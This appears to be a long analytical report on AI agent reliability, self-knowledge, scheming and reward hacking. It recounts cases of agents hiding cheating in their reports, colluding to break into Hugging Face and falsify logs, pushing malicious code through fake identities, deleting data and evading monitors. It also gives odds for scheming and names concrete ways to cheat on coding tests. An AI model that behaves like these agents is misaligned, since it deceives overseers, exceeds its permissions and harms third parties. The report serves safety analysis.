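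The figure of 188 is best treated as rough. Halamish and Tokarev sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7 and then reviewed them by hand. Their three main categories add up to 218, perhaps because some cases fall into more than one. The number of hidden corruption cases is 23 in their text but 29 in a chart. Some cases are also disputable. Halamish and Tokarev write that an Amazon agent decided to delete and recreate part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours. According to ICAEW, Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role" and said that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Both accounts could be true, so anyone classifying the incident has to choose which one to count.

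No independent dataset is available to check the figure. Cyera drew on both the OECD's official tracker and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. MIT researchers maintain an academic tracker, but it classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database. The OECD's entry on PocketOS is an AI-generated summary, with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The AI Incident Database groups its three reports on PocketOS under one incident number, which at least stops heavy press coverage from looking like several failures.

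Even a perfect list of public incidents would not give a failure rate. The number of incidents that reach the public is

public incidents = runs × failure rate × share of failures that become public.

Nobody publishes the number of successful runs, so 188 failures could mean a failure rate of one in ten thousand or one in a billion. The trend is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to firms letting agents work unattended. Their explanation is plausible, but the count would also rise tenfold, with no change in the failure rate, if agents did five times as much work and each failure was twice as likely to make the news.

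The share of failures that become public also varies greatly by type. A wiped database stops a business and is newsworthy, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may never be discovered. Suppose that one deletion in 100 becomes public but only one hidden corruption in 10,000. The 65 reported deletions would then represent 6,500 in total, and the 23 reported hidden corruptions would represent 230,000. These shares are invented, but Halamish and Tokarev agree that failures that leave no trace are almost certainly undercounted, and they expect such failures to become more common as agents improve.

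The same selection affects the evidence on alignment. In the July and September cases the agent reported the damage itself, and the agent at PocketOS admitted fault when Crane asked. These cases don't show that agents are generally honest about their mistakes, because users can't post about damage that an agent hid well. Halamish and Tokarev write that intent "never shows up in any of the cases", yet they also mention several in which systems deleted data and "covered their actions". A reader of news reports could not tell a deliberate cover-up from a false report like Ash's.

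## Can AI systems tell when they are wrong?

Whether a false report is a lie or a mistake depends on what the agent knew when it wrote it. Researchers have tested whether models can recognise when they don't know a fact, whether agents can predict their own failures, and whether models can report what they did and why.

### Recognising an unknown fact

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer without search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

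hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

In autumn 2026, the rates ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*) to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

A model that knows more can give wrong answers to a higher share of the questions it doesn't know. Suppose one model knows the answers to 50 questions out of 100, gives wrong answers to 20 of the others and declines 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. Another model knows 80 answers, gives 12 wrong ones and declines 8. Its rate is 12/20, or 60%, although it gives fewer wrong answers in total.

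Among real models, GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than any other except Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon also answers more questions correctly than Argon and has a higher rate. The last two columns of the table and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 can be calculated from the published scores by ignoring partly right answers.

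| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |

About one in five of Opus's answers is wrong, but Argon declines half the questions. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The test's overall score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer costs a firm *k* times what a right one earns, the model should answer only when it is more than *k*/(1 + *k*) sure, which is 80% when *k* is 4.

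Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero overall, and the best scored 4.8 out of 100. Carbon scores 54, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

A high hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model can't tell when it is likely to be wrong. The rate measures what a model does when it is unsure, and Jackson and colleagues point out that most benchmarks reward guessing. A model could detect its uncertainty and guess anyway because its training rewarded guessing. Asking for a confidence figure with each answer would help distinguish this from a failure to detect uncertainty. If wrong answers came with much lower confidence than correct ones, the model would be detecting its uncertainty but not acting on it.

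Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model, so it must have measured something different from OpenAI.

### Predicting failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

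The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and soon accepted only about half the contracts, which earned it a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing.

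Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious, which was enough to improve its results even though it was no better at telling which tasks it would fail. Suppose a model faces 100 such contracts, would fail half of them, and declines the 50 it is least sure of. If 30 of the declined contracts would have failed, it succeeds on 30 of the contracts it accepts, fails on 20, and makes $10. All the models chose fairly rationally given their estimates of success, so most of their losses came from those estimates being too high.

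In a third experiment, ten models gave a new estimate after every step of 499 longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each model estimate the chance of success on 100 harder software tasks. In one setup, the second copy was given only the task and the existing code, and in another it reviewed the finished work.

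| Model | Actual success | Forecast after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the work did not help any of the judges tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the judge from what makes the task hard.

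Judges that looked at unfinished work became more doubtful as it progressed, but this didn't help them tell which attempts would succeed. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much for attempts that went on to succeed. Telling the judge to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. This lowered all of GPT's forecasts by about the same amount, which a firm could do by subtracting a constant. It lowered Gemini's and Claude's forecasts more for failed attempts than for successful ones, though this too could be chance.

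These models are about a year old, but newer ones are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked open models to forecast how they would do on command-line tasks, and they overestimated their success rates by between 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) and 38 (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B). On a harder set of tasks, they lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. The most accurate agent in the Princeton study of reliability is also poor at discriminating between its successes and its failures.

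Training can correct much of this. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step. The reward was based on the Brier score, which compares the stated confidence with whether the whole attempt succeeded. The agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 90% earns 0.43. In a simulated household, training reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in performance.

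Simple cues accounted for part of the apparent skill. Hathidara trained the agent on recorded attempts, and in two of three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did. After he controlled for both cues, the trained agent's confidence was still informative, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

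The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. Predicting difficulty is still valuable because it might separate the tasks an agent always gets right from those it always gets wrong, which rerunning a task cannot do. These predictions help least with the erratic failures that make a system brittle.

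### Explaining its own behaviour

An agent's account of why it acted is useful only if the agent has some access to the causes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this access with "concept injection". Researchers add the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the model's activity while it processes something else. They ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The concept appears nowhere in the text, so the model can't find it by reading.

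According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected an injected concept in about 20% of trials and almost never reported one that wasn't there. The paper cites Lederman and Mahowald, who examined a rival explanation in which the injection makes ordinary text look unexpected to the model, and the model infers that something is wrong. Even when a model correctly detects a concept, it may invent details about it. Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", but the researchers thought their prompt might have suggested the phrase.

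Rivera and Africa, also cited there, raised detection of planted concepts to as much as 95.5% with a little extra training. So models may have more of this ability than they normally show, but noticing a planted concept is much easier than identifying what led to a decision.

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can omit what caused the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint was a cause of that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are now old, and a model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing out any steps. A long plan would be harder to carry out without writing any of it down.

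Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared models' reasoning with what the models told the user. The researchers gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, and also that the work would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to pass the faulty one.

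Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 episodes. They recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 97% of these episodes, but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30%. In 34%, they recognised it but left it out of the report or misrepresented the program. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained it clearly in 120 cheating episodes, while Kimi K3 did so in 70 of 83. The two Claude models never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes.

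In this experiment, the written reasoning was much more informative than the final report. Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts and relied on two AI judges, one of which was among the models that cheated. The gap between the two kinds of text is so large that judging errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

Models' answers about how they would behave did not reliably predict what they did. Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 hypothetical dilemmas, and it rejected the shortcut in all of them. It then cheated on 103 of 120 coding tasks.

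### Training models to confess

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to make models more honest about misconduct by training them to admit simple errors. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more.

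The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective when questioned afterwards. The trained version nearly always admitted it, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. In response to follow-up questions, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training did not stop the model from pursuing the secret objective.

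Li and colleagues also tested whether the model has to believe its own confession. They chose questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, so it seemed to believe that answer. Training it to call the answer false, which was correct, removed most of the effect on secret objectives, while training it to call the answer true restored much of it. So the method appears to teach a model to say what it believes, which will not help when the belief is wrong.

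The model could also read the secret objectives in its instructions. In one variation, the trained model answered questions about tasks that the original model had carried out. It still exposed many of the secrets, though less well, which suggests that it was largely reading the record rather than introspecting. A goal picked up in training would leave no such text, and the model might be unable to describe it. The trained model may also have confessed partly because it had become less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%.

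### Mistake or lie

A refund agent might report that it has sent a refund when no money has arrived. If it misread "request received" as "payment sent", the report is a mistake, and a clearer message from the payment system would prevent the next one. If it saw that the payment had failed but reported success because its training rewarded such reports, the report is a lie. A clearer message would not help then, and the developers would have to change what they reward or train the agent to admit failure.

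An agent that falsely reports "refund sent" without checking the payment status has no particular belief about whether the refund was sent, much like a model that guesses at a factual question. Requiring the agent to check the status before it reports would help.

Checking the payment record exposes the false report in each case, but doesn't show whether the agent was mistaken or dishonest. If developers penalise false reports, a mistaken agent may learn to look more carefully, while a dishonest one may learn to lie only about payments that nobody checks. Ozer and Nti cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to hide reward hacking from monitors that read their reasoning.

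To tell the cases apart, an investigator should compare the report with the agent's earlier reasoning and the information it had received. If the failed payment appears in that reasoning, an honest mistake is unlikely. Its absence is weaker evidence for an honest mistake, since models don't always write down what influences them.

An apology is even weaker evidence. When Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and when the agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken, each was answering a user who had just discovered the deletion. A language model can produce a plausible confession from the log and an angry question, whatever caused the deletion. An investigator could test this by giving the same log to a model that had no part in the incident and asking it to explain the deletion in the first person. If that model wrote much the same apology, the investigator would learn little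 from the original that wasn't already in the log.

The same caution applies to denials. Li and colleagues cite the Replit agent as a model that lied about deleting a database, but the public evidence does not show what the agent believed at the time.

### Does poor self-knowledge hinder deception?

Deliberate deception often requires an accurate sense of one's own abilities. Barkan and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test so that evaluators underestimate it. Suppose a model can solve 50 problems in 100 but thinks it can solve 80, and it wants to score 40. It picks 40 of the 80 at random, tries its best on those and fails the rest on purpose. If the 80 include all 50 it can solve, it will get only about 25 right. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to fall far enough below their target score for evaluators to notice. An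 overconfident agent would also misjudge when it could get around its overseers, and might be caught early.

This protection covers only deception that depends on an AI accurately forecasting its own success. Gemini 3.6 Flash left the faulty test out of its reports, which did not require an accurate estimate of its success rate. Overconfidence may also lead an agent to attempt harmful actions that a better-calibrated one would avoid, and a failed attempt can still do damage.

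The protection is also unlikely to last. Firms want agents that can tell when to hand a task to a person, and Hathidara's results suggest that fairly simple training can provide some of that ability. An agent that can predict which refunds it will get wrong is more useful to a firm, but the same skill would help a dishonest agent choose which problems to fail.

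## Does brittleness make AI scheming less likely?

Scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later, is much harder than deliberately underperforming on a test. The AI needs an aim that lasts from one run to the next. It has to know when someone is watching and misbehave only when nobody is. It must hide the evidence nearly every time, because a single careless log entry can expose it. It also has to carry out a long plan despite its own mistakes.

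A brittle system should be bad at scheming. Suppose a scheme takes 20 steps, the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the plan. The chance that all 20 steps go right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This figure doesn't account for the chance that the AI's aim changes along the way.

Several incidents in 2026 put these premises to the test. The largest was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

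### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can attack software, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reading the records, and they describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

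Perhaps 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents apparently wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Within hours of starting to talk, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from the research paper about the test that an automated scorer would check their records and reject any answer reached improperly. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer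 or access to it, though the investigators had little time to check the sorting.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack spread, more than 90% joined. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not read the agents' records, so they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

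The agents in this incident were coherent in pursuing a shared aim but brittle in judging whether it was worth pursuing, and their bad judgement did nothing to protect Hugging Face. They kept working toward the aim for several days, which does not look much like an AI that gets distracted and forgets its goal. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances because the results would help the group. But the whole effort rested on a false belief, and many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Some also crashed their own runs, and one impersonated another by accident.

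The incident was closer to reward hacking than to scheming, however. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer and often planned how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. The incident is therefore better evidence about the abilities a schemer would need than about any wish to scheme.

### How long does an aim have to last?

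There is little evidence that current models keep a stable aim of their own from one run to the next. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models did not work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compares the Hugging Face attack with incidents involving Anthropic's models. It concludes that the agents were focused on finishing the task at hand, or appearing to finish it, and not on any broader goal.

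But an agent whose aim lasts for only one task can do a lot of damage if the task is long, and some of OpenAI's agents ran for days. An aim can also continue after the agent that had it stops. The agent that started the message board met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. It sent the second agent its notes, and the second agent took over as the main coordinator.

Most of the agents didn't need notes to acquire the aim. About 95% were copies of one unreleased model, and they had similar tasks and read the same paper, so they developed the same aim. An aim that the situation recreates in every copy doesn't have to persist, but it should be easier to remove. If OpenAI had taken out the impossible tasks, most of the motive for cheating would probably have gone too, whereas a goal that a model had in every situation would have remained.

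### Does the AI know when someone is watching?

A scheming model would behave well in tests, so good behavior is weaker evidence of alignment when the model knows it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that such awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. The same dispute arose in October over tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or knew they were being tested. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so more tests of the same kind will not show which is correct.

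Models also misjudge whether a setting is real. In one case that IST describes, Mythos 5 was taking a security test and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It reasoned that its next step would be a real attack on the real internet and "not okay". It then decided that the setting was staged and went ahead, and the software it released ran on 15 computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test.

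An AI that can't reliably tell tests from the real world is less likely to scheme successfully, because it can misbehave in a test and get caught, or behave well in the real world and miss its chance. But the same confusion makes accidents more likely. An agent that isn't scheming but thinks nothing in a test matters can do real damage when it mistakes the real world for a test.

### How well do agents hide what they do?

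In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges current AIs "relatively bad" at concealing misbehavior from human reviewers. The recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description. At least 20% of those the investigators studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents also showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, though a scorer with full access could have read that too.

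Some agents do try to deceive people. In the most serious case in AISI's tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognized the deception and refused the code.

METR has also tested concealment with a person in the AI's place. According to a June progress report (METR 2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This protection depends on models planning in writing that a monitor can read, so it would weaken if they needed to write less down.

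This evidence, like news reports of agent failures, would not include successful concealment. Wijk and colleagues say they could have missed subtler forgeries. They had about 1,300 records to read, many of them millions of words long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

People can also overlook misbehavior that nobody has hidden. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, from January, which was discovered only in August because the search had left out some of the transcripts. A scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

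### Can a long plan survive mistakes?

An AI that fixed nine in ten of its mistakes would complete the 20 steps 90% of the time instead of 36%. But a schemer has fewer chances to fix its mistakes than an honest agent, because someone may notice them first. If overseers spot half of the mistakes before the AI can fix them, it would succeed only 60% of the time, even if it fixed all the others.

Agents working together can also correct each other. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent confidently predicted when the group's machines would next restart, and others soon showed the prediction was wrong. When an agent responsible for a shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and did the job itself. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, however long it ran. But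 the agents did not correct the belief about the scorer. Agents that share a model and a source tend to make correlated errors, and a group can be good at fixing slips but still miss a mistake in its basic assumptions.

Models are also becoming more persistent. According to IST, OpenAI said that earlier models had encountered the same weakness in its test environment and given up.

How much brittleness protects people also depends on how many abilities a dangerous act requires. Morris and colleagues set out both sides of this question. Suppose there are five relevant abilities and an AI has a 50% chance of being good enough at each. If it needs all five, its chance of success is 3%. If it needs only one, its chance is 97%. A break-in seems to need only a few. OpenAI's agents were excellent at finding flaws in software and poor at working out what they needed, and the first ability was enough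 to get them into Hugging Face. Staying there was harder, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the attack accelerated. Holding power over a company or a country against people who are trying to take it back would presumably need many more abilities, so brittleness is a better defence against a lasting takeover than against a damaging break-in.

### A thousand clumsy attempts

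Scheming that rarely succeeds is still dangerous if AI systems attempt it often enough. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% would only delay the first success, since the chance of at least one would still be 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000.

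Misbehavior can be common enough that it is likely to occur at least once over repeated runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would include at least one such case about 90% of the time. These actions were not successful schemes, and AISI had deliberately turned off some safeguards and left internet access on, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

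The attempts also may not be independent. If a trick always works against one company in 100 and never works against the rest, 1,000 attempts against the same company still have only a 1% chance of succeeding even once.

The bigger omission is that failures attract attention. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *e* the chance that a failed attempt leads people to discover the whole effort and stop it. The effort continues after an attempt only if the attempt fails and nobody stops it, so the chance *S* of eventual success satisfies

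*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*S*,

which gives

*S* = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*].

| Success per attempt | Chance that a failure ends the effort | Chance of success before that |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

If each failure carries a 10% risk of exposure, the AI's chance of eventually succeeding falls from near certainty to about 9%. The last row has the same result as the first because an AI that is ten times clumsier does just as well if people are ten times less likely to stop it. So when attempts take little effort, the chance that people notice a failure and act on it is a much better guide to the danger than the success rate of a single attempt.

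A developer can notice that an agent is misbehaving and still be slow to stop it. Rein links to an OpenAI report on an agent that had reached a chatbot outside its permitted environment. A monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours.

Brittleness should make scheming easier to detect, since a clumsy agent leaves more evidence. But it also makes failed attempts harder to distinguish from ordinary accidents. If a firm's agents delete the wrong files every week, a deliberate deletion will not raise much suspicion.

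### Low risk because of limited ability

AI companies already rely on a version of this argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. The first claim in its case is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

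In October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

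The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

If they are right, brittleness is a large part of what currently protects people from scheming. That is reassuring about the models they considered, but much less so about later ones. Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that its models might already have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Customers are also paying AI companies to remove the weaknesses that this argument depends on.

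### Do failed attempts work as warnings?

If early schemes are clumsy, people should see some of them fail and have time to respond. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A congressional subcommittee asked for a briefing on the Hugging Face attack, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last.

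It was not the first, however. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to the company's own account, which Wijk and colleagues relay. On 4 July their activity overloaded a shared system and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, fixed the security flaw that agents had exploited, and moved to a fresh copy of the system, which wiped the old messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving each other messages again. They still had impossible tasks and the same inclination to cheat.

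Companies also have an interest in calling such events glitches. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cases in which Claude had broken into real systems were the result of "misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back. Claude could not have reached those systems without the misconfiguration, but that doesn't explain why it carried on after reasoning that the action might be a real attack. Exaggerating the incidents is also dangerous, because a public that has heard several false alarms may ignore a true one. IST complains that most analysis of the incidents has been either very alarmist or too quick to play them down.

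If an AI can try repeatedly, it is more likely to succeed eventually when people dismiss its failed attempts as glitches. Suppose each failure still has a 10% chance of coming to light, but people dismiss four out of five of the failures they discover. The chance that a failure ends the effort drops to 2%, and the AI's chance of eventual success rises from 9% to 34%.

To find out whether an incident was a glitch, someone has to trace its cause. METR has called for investigations into whether a particular round of training reinforced the behavior and whether the planned fix would remove the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The six-day investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

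Without that knowledge, developers may train away only the visible symptom. Cotra observes that it is already hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on alignment tests. A drop in clumsy scheming attempts would be just as ambiguous, because the models might have stopped scheming or might have learned to hide it.

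## Does brittleness make AI more likely to game its goals or break its rules?

Cheating on a task takes few of the abilities that scheming requires. An agent only has to find a way to pass that is easier than doing the work. It doesn't need a goal that lasts beyond the task, or to know when anyone is watching. A brittle agent may cheat more because it fails at the work more often.

### How a coding agent cheats

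Suppose a firm's refund program pays $110 on a $100 claim whenever the customer has used a voucher. A test runs the program on such a claim and fails unless the answer is $100. The firm asks a coding agent to make all the tests pass. The agent tries four repairs to the program, and none of them work. It then changes the expected answer in the test file from $100 to $110. Every test now passes and the agent reports success, but the program still overpays.

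This is reward hacking, and locking the test file would not prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes two other methods. The agent can make the program exit before the test compares any answers, or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs.

This story doesn't require the agent to have any goal beyond finishing the task. The same is true of some more serious misbehavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Claude's break-ins that summer partly to poor security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

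### Why training rewards it

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a computer scores them, and training makes the behavior in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a cheat earns as much as a repair. Suppose a share *h* of attempts cheat, cheating always works, and an honest attempt passes with probability *s*. The share of passing attempts that cheat is then

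*h* / [*h* + (1 − *h*)*s*].

If the model starts by cheating in 5% of attempts, the result depends heavily on how good it is at the honest work.

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Share of passing attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 0% | 100% |

A model learns to cheat mainly from tasks it can't yet do. Jose and Stastny used this to train a model to cheat. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about two methods of cheating. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated on almost every attempt by the end.

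Trained models also cheat when they can't succeed honestly. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 had to beat a much stronger chess program. It tampered with the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly (recounted in Ward 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute once set a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had impossible tasks.

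### How often do agents cheat?

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

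| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan funds these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

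An average cheating rate of about 4% can describe two very different agents. One always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. This behavior is consistent rather than brittle, so its developer can find the problem and check that a fix works. The other agent is brittle in its honesty, cheating in one run out of 25 in every scenario with no pattern that anyone can see.

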